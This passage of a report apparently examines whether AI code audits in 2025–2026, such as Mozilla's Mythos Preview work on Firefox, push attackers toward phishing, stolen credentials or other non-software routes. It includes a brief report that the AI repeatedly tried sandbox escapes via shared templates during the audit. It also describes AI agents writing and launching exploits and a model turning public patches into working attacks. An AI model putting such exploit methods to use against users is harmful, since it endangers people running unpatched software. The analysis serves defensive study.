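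Email's share of intrusions fell by 16 percentage points. If voice phishing was negligible in 2022, its share rose by 11 points, for a displacement share of about 0.7. This is only a rough guide, because Mandiant's percentages cover intrusions whose starting point it could identify and would change if it investigated more cases of another kind. Another 10% of the intrusions in 2025 began with access that a different group had already gained, some of which may have come from an email.

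Microsoft's incident investigators saw a similar but smaller shift. Between the financial years 2024 and 2025, phishing fell from 8% to 6% of their cases while other social engineering rose from 8% to 10%, so the total stayed at 16%. Elsewhere Microsoft attributes 28% of breaches to phishing and social engineering combined, evidently on a different basis. The year-to-year change is therefore more informative than the level, though a change of two percentage points could easily be chance.

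Phishing emails remain very common, though fewer serious intrusions begin with one. Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter, malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat and calling program, rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Many callers claimed to be from the IT help desk. Attackers have therefore mostly added calls to email rather than replacing it. A growing share of the calls go unanswered or end quickly.

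Some disruptions reduce attacks without an equal rise elsewhere. In March 2026 Microsoft acted against the servers behind Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that criminals rent to get past multi-factor login. The service sent an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025, but only 1.2 million in June 2026, and no other service had replaced it at a similar scale by then. Phishing pages hidden behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated scanners, fell by more than 81% from their March peak. However, Microsoft was assessing its own operation after only a few months, and criminal markets, such as the one for exploit kits, can take longer than that to recover or collapse.

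### How fast and how far attackers moved

The hardening efforts differed in how quickly attackers responded, where they went and whether the total number of attacks fell:

| Hardening | Speed of the response | Main destination | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages and other hardening of phones and browsers | Several years | Other software, especially company products | No lasting fall in zero-days |
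| Macro block | Months, starting before the block | Other attachments, later ClickFix | Macro attacks nearly vanished; effect on the total unknown |
| Email filters and multi-factor login | About three years | Phone calls, stolen sessions, program accounts | Attacks on accounts rose 32% in the first half of 2025 |

Microsoft suggests the 32% rise may reflect attackers' use of AI to write more convincing messages. If so, some of the rise would have happened whatever defenders did.

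The difference in speed probably reflects how much work the alternatives take. A criminal can put the same malware into another type of file in an afternoon, but finding and exploiting a flaw in an unfamiliar firewall takes specialists much longer. The hardening also arrived at different speeds, with Google introducing Rust gradually, mainly through new code, and Microsoft changing a default setting for nearly everyone within a few months. An AI audit that fixes hundreds of flaws in a few weeks would be as sudden as the macro block, but attackers would still have to find new exploits, which is slower than switching file types.

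In all of these cases, attackers mostly switched to the most similar method still available. Attackers who could no longer rely on browser flaws looked for flaws in other products, while email scammers began deceiving people by phone. The rise in voice phishing is therefore poor evidence that secure code drives attackers toward people, because the email attacks it replaced also targeted people.

Switching from email to phone calls also hurts some attackers more than others. On 1 June 2026 one criminal used automated emails to reach more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A human caller can deceive only one person at a time, so a criminal who depends on volume loses a great deal by switching. The change matters little to an intelligence service that wants one lab's model weights, since it may need to deceive only one person at the help desk.

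## AI code auditing and the prediction of displacement, 2025–2026

An AI code audit removes flaws from existing code, unlike exploit mitigations or the use of Rust for new code. In 2026 audits found hundreds of flaws in programs that experts had been checking for decades, and some security specialists predicted that attackers would target people instead. Whether they do depends on how many usable flaws the audits leave, because an attacker who loses one can look for another.

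### How an audit works

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has described its audits in detail. One flaw they found involved tables on web pages. Firefox stored a number in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 65,535. It normally capped the number, but a special setting for table cells let a page with more rows than that get past the cap and overflow the space. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a process with roughly six steps:

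1. Engineers, helped by automated signals, choose the files and functions to search. Each file goes to a separate AI agent on a temporary virtual machine.
2. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about how it could fail, such as a number that outgrows its space.
3. The agent tests the hypothesis by writing a web page that should trigger the flaw and opening it in Firefox, while another tool watches for misuse of memory.
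4. The system discards findings it can't reproduce and those that duplicate known bugs. Engineers judge how serious the rest are.
5. Engineers write a patch, review it and test it.
6. Mozilla ships the patch in a new release, and users install it.

The testing step made audits practical. Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws just by reading the code, but the models raised too many false alarms. An engineer may need hours to disprove a plausible but false report that an AI can write in seconds.

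AI agents also find flaws that older tools miss. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes, had missed the table flaw for years. Two other bugs on Mozilla's list were 15 and 20 years old. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cautions that a flaw's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and that private researchers may have known about an old flaw all along.

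Google also uses AI systems to find and fix vulnerabilities, and deSouza lists Big Sleep and CodeMender among them. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Big Sleep found a zero-day in the database software SQLite in October 2024, and Mozilla's work differs from that mainly in scale.

### What a finding costs

Searching code for flaws with AI is cheap. Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview a thousand times in one campaign, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings. *Demystifying the Mythos* calculates that if "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833. The run that found the campaign's best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

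Checking the findings can cost as much as producing them. In early 2026 an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 reports on Firefox in two weeks, of which 22 were vulnerabilities. If checking each report took an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100–250 an hour, it would have cost $255–2,545 per vulnerability. Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the reported bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), so most of the other 90 reports evidently described real bugs with no effect on security.

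Exploits are priced far above these costs, but a working exploit takes much more than finding a single flaw. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a way into Chrome and $5–7 million for one into an iPhone. It was buying reliable, exclusive attacks that get through every layer of protection. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn Firefox flaws into exploits and got two crude ones, which worked only in a test version with security features removed.

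### Firefox and the claim that defects are finite

Mozilla fixed the 22 flaws from Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 more. The number of security fixes changed as follows:

| Period | Security fixes in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
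| Firefox 159 alone, 27 October 2026 | 167 |

The April total includes the 271 flaws, another 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 more that Mozilla found itself. Mythos Preview also found roughly a third of those 111, but Mozilla fixed them in releases other than Firefox 150. Other AI models found another third, and older techniques such as fuzzing found the rest.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It rates a flaw as high if ordinary browsing could trigger it and it causes a crash typical of exploitable bugs. Mozilla usually does not build an exploit to check. Most of the flaws would not be enough on their own to take over Firefox, because an attacker also has to escape the sandbox around each website. None was rated critical, a rating Mozilla reserves for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to have used. The flaws therefore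 count as zero-days under RAND's broad definition but not under Google's.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* drew a hopeful conclusion from these results. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert labour searching for it, while defenders can't afford to have experts search everything that carefully. If a machine can cheaply find whatever an expert can, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla had seen no type of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. It had also seen none that an elite researcher would have missed, so it doubts that future models will reveal entirely new kinds. "The defects are finite," it wrote, and defenders can now hope to find them all.

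Six months later, Firefox still had many serious flaws to fix. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that 108 of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159 were high severity. That share (65%) is almost the same as among the 271 flaws in April (66%), so the audits don't seem to have used up the serious flaws first. Firefox had also moved to a faster release cycle in September, so the 167 fixes cover a shorter period than a single release did in April.

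Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same months of 2025. Seven times the old rate would be 140–210 a month, well below April's peak but far above any month before 2026.

Counts of CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, are a worse guide. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under three entries. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

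Even accurate counts of fixes can't show how many flaws remain, because they also rise when Mozilla searches harder or gets a better model. The overlap between independent searches would be more informative. If one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80 and 40 are on both lists, the first search caught half of the flaws found by the second. This suggests that it caught about half of all the flaws, so the total is roughly 200. Two AI models probably miss many of the same flaws, though, which would make this estimate too low.

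Mozilla's logs show that the AI repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by tampering with shared templates that Firefox's privileged code relies on, a method that human researchers had used in recent years. Every such attempt failed because Mozilla had since frozen those templates by default, a design change that protected Firefox even against flaws that nobody had found yet.

### One vulnerability in curl

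Curl is a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, was less impressed by Mythos Preview. His *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code that somebody with access to the model ran for him in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team concluded that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about twenty lesser bugs, with hardly any false positives.

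Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing, but he was comparing Mythos with other AI tools. Those tools had already led to 200–300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so there was less left to find. He also thinks AI tools in general are far better than traditional ones at finding flaws in source code, and that any project that starts using them will probably find a huge number.

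One scan of curl with a leading model found a single vulnerability, only a small part of what other people, many of them also using AI, found at around the same time. By late May the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record, with half of the release cycle still to go. Security reports were arriving at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and their quality was higher than ever.

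Every curl vulnerability since October 2023 had been of low or medium severity. In a later post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes the findings of another AI scan as so trivial that curl might leave the programme if they don't improve. Curl may therefore be close to what a successful audit looks like, with a steady supply of small bugs and very few that an attacker would want. But its code reflects decades of careful engineering as well as AI auditing, and most software has had neither.

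### Did Mythos find more, or did companies search more?

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

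Epoch AI, a research group, doesn't credit the whole rise to the model. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using it, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Curl's experience supports this view, since other AI tools had left Mythos so little to find. The security company AISLE also claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw in code already singled out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

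Epoch AI was more confident about exploits. On a combined index of about fifteen security tests, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range three to thirteen months). Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages for an audit were probably fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

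Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. If thoroughness depends mostly on spending, a company can pay for a more thorough audit, but a state can outspend it to search for the bugs the audit missed.

### What a comprehensive audit would need to cover

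Firefox and curl are favourable cases for an audit because their source code is public and people actively maintain them. Much of the software an AI lab depends on comes from other companies as binaries, finished programs supplied without source code. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier lists AI's ability to analyse such programs among the main unknowns, though he expects it to become good enough soon.

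Flaws in old devices are harder to fix, because many internet-connected cameras and industrial controllers run software that no security team maintains, and some can't accept updates at all. Schneier predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably patch them. Attackers would then still be exploiting software flaws, but in different software.

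Code also keeps changing. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that AI-written programs were generally full of vulnerabilities, but that models were improving. Mozilla's claim that defects are finite depends on people being able to understand how the software works, and Mozilla worries that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding and gain bugs faster than anyone can find them.

Outsiders can follow Firefox's progress because Mozilla publishes its fixes. They have no comparable way to check Anthropic's statement that Claude is "extremely effective" at securing the company's systems, because a lab's internal code is private.

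Finally, a patch has to reach the machines it is meant to protect. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, without saying which ones concern security. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether GLM 5.3, an AI model anyone can download, could work out which changes fixed vulnerabilities and build attacks on users who didn't have the fixes yet. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model had the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public by that version's release date. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

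Each fix for a flaw found in an audit can therefore help attackers until users install the update. Antipov reports that Mozilla has halved its release cycle, moved to weekly updates, and gone back to keeping the tests that accompany a fix secret until the fix ships. It also plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times, so an attacker who learns of a flaw in one layer still has to find a flaw in another without help from a published fix.

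A lab can force its employees' browsers to update, but it may delay patching the servers that run its models for fear of breaking them. An attacker whose zero-day has been found by an audit could study a published patch to identify the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on the unpatched servers instead of bribing an engineer.

### When discovery outruns repair

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models what happens when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Leaving out the flaws that disappear when programmers rewrite or retire code, the core of the model is:

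d*U*/d*t* = *η* − *kλU*

d*B*/d*t* = *θkλU* − *r*

Here *U* is the number of hidden flaws and *η* is the rate at which new ones appear. Without AI, defenders find a share *λ* of the hidden flaws each period, and AI multiplies that share by *k*. A share *θ* of the discoveries needs action and joins the backlog, *B*. The repair rate, *r*, can't exceed the team's capacity.

Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws and gains 10 a month. Its team finds 1% of the hidden flaws each month, which is 10, so the number hidden stays at 1,000. Then AI makes the search ten times faster, and the team finds 10% a month, starting with 100. If every flaw found needs a fix and the team can make 40 fixes a month, the backlog grows for 11 months, to nearly 290 flaws, and clears in the 29th month. If the team could make 80 fixes a month, the backlog would peak at about 34 flaws and clear in the seventh month.

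In the long run, the number of hidden flaws settles at *η*/(*kλ*), which is 100 in this example. The faster search removes nine tenths of them but never all, because new ones keep arriving. If AI-written code added 50 flaws a month instead of 10, hidden flaws would settle at 500, and a team that could fix only 40 a month would fall further behind every month. Mozilla's description of defects as finite fits a program at one moment, but it doesn't fit well while people are still writing the program.

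Backlogs are dangerous mainly if attackers can find the same flaws, which Faghani assumes they can do faster with AI. In simulated networks of 260 systems, with flaws discovered at eight times the normal rate, the average risk score was 0.66 after doubling repair capacity, 0.83 after weakening the connections between systems by 60%, and 0.62 after doing both. In the abstract, Faghani recommends separating systems over faster repair alone for networks built around a few hubs, but in these simulations, which used such a network, faster repair reduced risk more than weakening connections did. Faghani also assumed the model's settings rather than measuring them at a real company.

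The Firefox and curl cases suggest that the bottleneck is real. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. At curl, where five maintainers attended the annual meeting, Stenberg spent almost all his time on security reports and wrote that he might soon have to cut his hours. AI labs have money to hire engineers, but they depend on many small projects like curl.

### Three forecasts of where attackers will go

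Schneier states the displacement prediction most clearly. Even if AI removes nearly every vulnerability, he writes, attackers will deceive users and steal their credentials, or look for loopholes, which are things a system allows but its designers never intended. The callers who persuaded employees to approve a malicious business application in 2025 were already doing both. Schneier considers this shift some progress, because "at least we're pushing attacks up the stack", away from the code and toward the people who use it.

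This argument is about an optimistic future and includes no data on attackers. Schneier also expects attackers to keep hunting for subtle software flaws that nobody else knows about, as the major intelligence agencies do today. He notes that AI-generated fakes make it easier to deceive people, so deception could become more common without any displacement.

Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant expect software attacks to increase first. DeSouza writes that code will eventually be "more difficult to exploit than ever", but that the transition creates "a critical window of risk" while attackers use AI against software not yet hardened. Groups that once used zero-days sparingly may use them freely, and less skilled attackers may start using them too. Google sells security products for such a period, but the GLM 5.3 experiment supports the concern.

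Schneier's forecast is compatible with this one because he describes a later stage. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. If both forecasts are right, displacement toward people would begin only after the surge in software attacks has passed, so a rise in exploitation during 2026 would not count against the prediction of displacement.

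A third view is that audits will change little because attackers already prefer cheaper methods. *Demystifying the Mythos* gives the example of an attacker trying to break into a service that distributes software packages. Buying stolen passwords, recruiting an insider or setting up a fake company may be cheaper and more reliable than developing a zero-day. An audit would then raise the cost of a method the attacker wasn't going to use, and there would be few software attacks to displace.

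That is probably true of most criminals, but less so of capable attackers. According to the same paper, public statistics miss many of the most sophisticated attacks because the attackers keep them quiet and choose targets that seldom report incidents. Exploit prices also suggest that capable attackers differ. A buyer who pays $5 million for a way into an iPhone has presumably decided that bribery or deception would be worse, perhaps because the owner might notice or the person approached might talk. Audits could deprive such buyers of the exploits they rely on, but these buyers are also the best able to pay for replacements.

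## What attackers did while AI audited code, 2025–2026

Google Cloud forecast that software attacks would increase first, and the record so far fits that forecast. Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, and no published evidence shows that an AI audit pushed any group toward another route of attack. But the best-known statistics cover attacks before the large audits, and later ones mostly concern criminals rather than spies.

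### What displacement would look like

If audits push attackers toward people or suppliers, attacks through audited code should fall compared with attacks through similar unaudited code. The groups that used to exploit the audited code should use other routes more often. Both changes should come long enough after the audit for attackers to have lost their exploits and prepared other attacks.

A single one of these signs is not enough, because other explanations predict part of the same pattern:

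| Explanation | Attacks through audited code | Attacks through other software | Attacks by non-software routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement to non-software routes | Fall | Little change | Rise |
| Displacement to other software | Fall | Rise | Little change |
| Attackers give up | Fall | Little change | Little change |
| AI makes every kind of attack cheaper | Rise | Rise | Rise |

Several of these could be true at once. Suppose cheaper attacks raise the number of attempts everywhere by half, while audits stop a third of those on audited code. The number of attacks through audited code then stays the same (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), and anyone looking only at that code would conclude that the audits had no effect.

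Mozilla shipped its first large batch of AI-found fixes in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April. Figures for 2025 therefore cover only what attackers did before the audits.

### Google's figures for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Attackers exploited very few of them, about one in 431 by the count in Markovic (2026), *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Still, they exploited more than in the previous year:

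| | All of 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| Monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rated high risk | 28 | 75 |

Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so n-days account for roughly 60% of the increase. Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, when Google counted 22. The other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly above the 2025 level.

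Flaws that Google rated high risk account for the whole increase. Attackers exploited 99 other flaws in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, just over eight a month in both periods. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for the news site The Record, quotes a Google analyst who defines a high-risk flaw as one that lets an attacker do direct, notable harm without having to overcome any major obstacle. The share of exploited flaws rated high risk therefore rose, whereas it should have fallen if audits had begun to deprive attackers of good flaws and they were settling for worse ones.

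Google counted flaws rather than attacks, and one flaw can be used by a single spy or by thousands of criminals. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write and run exploits, broke into the first real target in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. That campaign would add only a few entries to Google's count.

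VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found a much smaller increase. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, added 495 to its list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published vulnerabilities grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck's results differ from Google's partly because its period ended in June, before the August zero-days. The lists also differ in content, as a third of VulnCheck's entries are flaws in systems for publishing websites, many in small add-ons. Neither list shows a fall in the number of flaws that attackers use.

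### The BeyondTrust flaw

BeyondTrust sells software that lets administrators and support staff control a company's computers remotely. An AI research agent called Hacktron AI found a flaw in the software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Markovic reports that Google saw one group exploit the flaw within four days of its disclosure in February 2026, and five more groups within seven days. The intruders gave themselves more access rights, stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

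The agent found a serious flaw that the maker could then fix, but the announcement probably alerted at least some of the six groups. Customers who patched on the first day benefited from the discovery, while those who waited a week may have been in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. An AI lab that lets contractors in through remote-access software would also have to patch such a flaw before attackers used it.

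VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which it considers close to the 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities. The comparison isn't quite fair. The 1.4% is all 495 newly exploited flaws divided by the number published in the same six months, but three in ten of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Without those, the rate falls to 1% or less. Attackers may therefore exploit AI-found flaws a little more often than others, though 14 cases are too few to be sure.

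A higher rate would not be surprising. Google found that half of the flaws it identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. It says the main reason is that researchers tend to point AI agents at important infrastructure.

Even fewer known attacks used flaws found by Project Glasswing. VulnCheck traced 126 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's 23,019 reported findings, and attackers had exploited one of the 126. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could find them, in which case the audits prevented attacks that might now reappear elsewhere. It is also possible that attackers would never have used most of these flaws, so the audits had few attacks to displace.

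If attackers used one in 431 of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, which is Google's overall rate, they would have used fewer than one of the 271. That rate is probably too low here, because Firefox is a popular browser and unannounced flaws are more useful to spies than patched ones. But even at ten times the rate, the audit would have removed only about six flaws that attackers would have used.

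### Why the share of a route can mislead

Exploited vulnerabilities started 31% of the breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly report, up from 20% a year earlier, while the share started by stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Exploitation ranked first for the first time in the report's 19 years. Mandiant found that exploits started 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, almost the same as the 33% in its earlier figures.

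These numbers are too old to test displacement, although they appear to be evidence against it. Verizon's data covers November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), and Mandiant's covers January to December 2025. Verizon (2026) noted that its data came before the latest AI models. Verizon also began to count pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, as a separate category. Security Point Break (2026) reports that this change explains some of the fall in credential abuse.

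Shares can also move in the opposite direction from the number of attacks. Suppose an investigator sees 1,000 break-ins in one year, 200 of them through software flaws. The next year email filters improve and the total drops to 600, of which 186 use software flaws:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through software flaws | 200 | 186 |
| Break-ins by other routes | 800 | 414 |
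| Share through software flaws | 20% | 31% |

The shares match Verizon's exactly, yet software break-ins fell by 7%. The software share could equally fall while software break-ins rise. If they had risen to 300 and the others to 1,700, the software share would have fallen to 15%, which might have looked like displacement.

Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) provides a real case. Among the ransomware cases whose starting point the company could determine, stolen credentials fell from 67% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and exploited services rose from 14% to 28%. It would be easy to conclude that criminals had swapped passwords for exploits. But the number of ransomware incidents reported to Beazley also rose by 38%. If the second quarter had 100 cases, the figures work out roughly as follows:

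| Way in | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 67 | 65 |
| Exploited services | 14 | 39 |
| Everything else | 19 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 138 |

Criminals used stolen credentials about as often as before and exploits much more often, assuming Beazley could equally often determine how attacks began in both quarters.

### Break-ins after the audits began

Three sets of figures cover the third quarter of 2026, several months after Project Glasswing began. Johnson (2026), in *IR trends Q3 2026*, describes the cases handled by Cisco's Talos group, and Hackmageddon's *Q3 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026) is an independent tally of 588 publicly known incidents. With Beazley's ransomware cases, they can stand beside the older figures:

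| Source | Period | Share that began with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | November 2024–October 2025 | 31% |
| Mandiant | January–December 2025 | 32% |
| Johnson | July–September 2026 | About 33% |
| Hackmageddon | July–September 2026 | 30.4% |
| Beazley Security (ransomware only) | July–September 2026 | 28% |

The share was about three in ten both before and after the audits. The sources have different clients and methods, so a moderate change could go unnoticed, but a large move away from software would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

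The Talos figures also show that a single quarter can easily mislead. Phishing started more than half of Talos's cases in the second quarter, but its share fell to slightly over a third in the next. In July, before that fall, *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) reported phishing as the dominant way in. The second-quarter figure came right after the April audits and matched what displacement would predict.

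Johnson also describes many attackers who phoned employees, posed as the IT help desk and persuaded them to allow remote access. Such calls were already replacing email phishing before the audits. Beazley reports that police acted that quarter against prominent members of ShinyHunters, a group known for deceiving people by phone. The arrests further complicate the comparison because they may have reduced attacks through people for reasons unrelated to software.

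### Why attackers are using more software flaws

AI makes exploits easier to develop for attackers as well as auditors. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI, for use in a mass attack. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack system that exploited patched flaws without human input. Beazley investigated an intrusion in which AI agents tried several vulnerabilities until one worked, then moved through the network and copied sensitive data. The agents kept notes on each stage and used no new techniques.

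These cases may still be unusual. The security company Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That figure could be too low, because attackers don't always leave evidence that they used AI. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek accepts that AI has caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but says that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". In the documented cases, people still chose the targets.

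Disclosure helps attackers too, as the GLM 5.3 experiment showed with Firefox. Google thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to search for new zero-days. This would explain why n-days account for most of the increase in exploited flaws. Rapid7 found that attackers began exploiting 43 serious flaws that quarter, an average of three days after disclosure. Of those flaws, 34 required neither a login nor any action by the victim.

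Verizon found that companies' median time to fully patch a known exploited flaw rose from 32 to 43 days, and the share they had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. These figures predate the large audits, which have added to the work. Microsoft released more than 900 fixes in September 2026, compared with 50 to 150 in a normal month previously, and Oracle's July update contained 1,448. In December, Jones (2026) reported in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that the security company Palo Alto Networks had warned that security teams would need structural changes to cope.

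Cosandal and colleagues model this race between attackers and defenders. Each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at rate *λ*, and exploits the flaw and leaves at rate *θ*, so the number of attackers grows at rate *λ* − *θ*. Defenders discover a hidden flaw at rate *δ*. New flaws arise at rate *γ*, and the team can patch them at rate *μ*. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if both of these conditions hold:

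*λ* − *θ* < *δ*  and  *λ* − *θ* < *μ* − *γ*

An equal boost from AI to both sides can leave defenders worse off. Suppose *λ* is 1.5 a month while *θ* and *δ* are both 1. The number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.5, and defenders discover flaws faster, at a rate of 1. If AI triples *λ* and *δ* but leaves *θ* unchanged, the attackers' growth rate rises to 3.5 and the discovery rate only to 3. The first condition then fails, however quickly the team patches.

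The result is infinite because a few flaws stay open for an unusually long time and attract ever more attackers. Real attackers are limited in number, and in a second version of the model their interest can fade. The second condition is the repair bottleneck that Faghani also modelled.

### No comparison of audited and unaudited software

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of attacks on audited software with attacks on similar unaudited software. VulnCheck comes closest, but it tracked individual AI-found flaws after their discovery. Its figures can't show whether attackers gave up on Firefox, for example, or moved from it to another browser. Nor has anyone published figures on whether the same groups moved from attacking audited code to using bribery, deception or suppliers.

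Firefox alone would make a poor test because browser zero-days are rare. Google counted fewer than nine across all browsers in 2025. If attackers normally used two Firefox zero-days a year, a year with none would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Researchers would have to pool many audited products and compare them with unaudited products that attackers find equally attractive.

Anyone measuring the effect of AI code audits would also need to count zero-days and n-days separately, because a combined total could hide a real benefit. An audit should reduce zero-days in the audited product, but the patches it produces may increase n-day attacks for a while.

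Even finding out which software has been audited is difficult. Google notes that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities has no standard label for AI discoveries, and that cloud companies often fix flaws found this way in their own systems without adding them to the catalogue. An "unaudited" comparison group would therefore include some audited software, which would make the effect of auditing look smaller than it was.

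Software for building and running AI systems is worth watching because labs and their suppliers may depend on it. Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in such software in 2026. About half were in frameworks for coordinating AI agents, and 212 were in programs that run models and answer users' requests. Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful and had seen no zero-days, while VulnCheck's broader list includes 28 exploited flaws in AI products. Attackers used two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to get in and collect credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Claude. Attackers can use logins stolen from one company in this way to attack another.

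### What is known about capable attackers

Most of these counts consist mainly of attacks by criminals. Hackmageddon classed 77.1% of its incidents as cybercrime, and all of Beazley's figures on how attackers got in come from ransomware cases. The counts are therefore little guide to what an intelligence service would do after losing an exploit.

Johnson describes attacks on telephone companies, most of which Talos attributed to Chinese state groups, including Salt Typhoon. The intruders routinely got in with valid credentials and through a known 2023 flaw in the web pages for managing network equipment. They then created privileged accounts and switched off the logs. Some victims had relied on passwords alone.

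These groups were already using two routes, stolen credentials and a software flaw that had been public for about three years. An AI audit that finds new flaws would not have closed the software route, but installing an old patch would have. The intruders might then have relied more on stolen credentials. That would be displacement caused by patching, and Talos's count of how often each route appears could not show it.

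Evidence of espionage also arrives late. In 2025 the median espionage intrusion that Mandiant investigated went undetected for 122 days. Intrusions that used Brickstorm, a stealthy backdoor, went undetected for 393 days on average. A spy who changed methods when Project Glasswing began in April 2026 and stayed hidden for 393 days would be detected in about May 2027. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so the victim might never learn which route the spy had used.

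## Non-software routes into AI labs, 2023–2026

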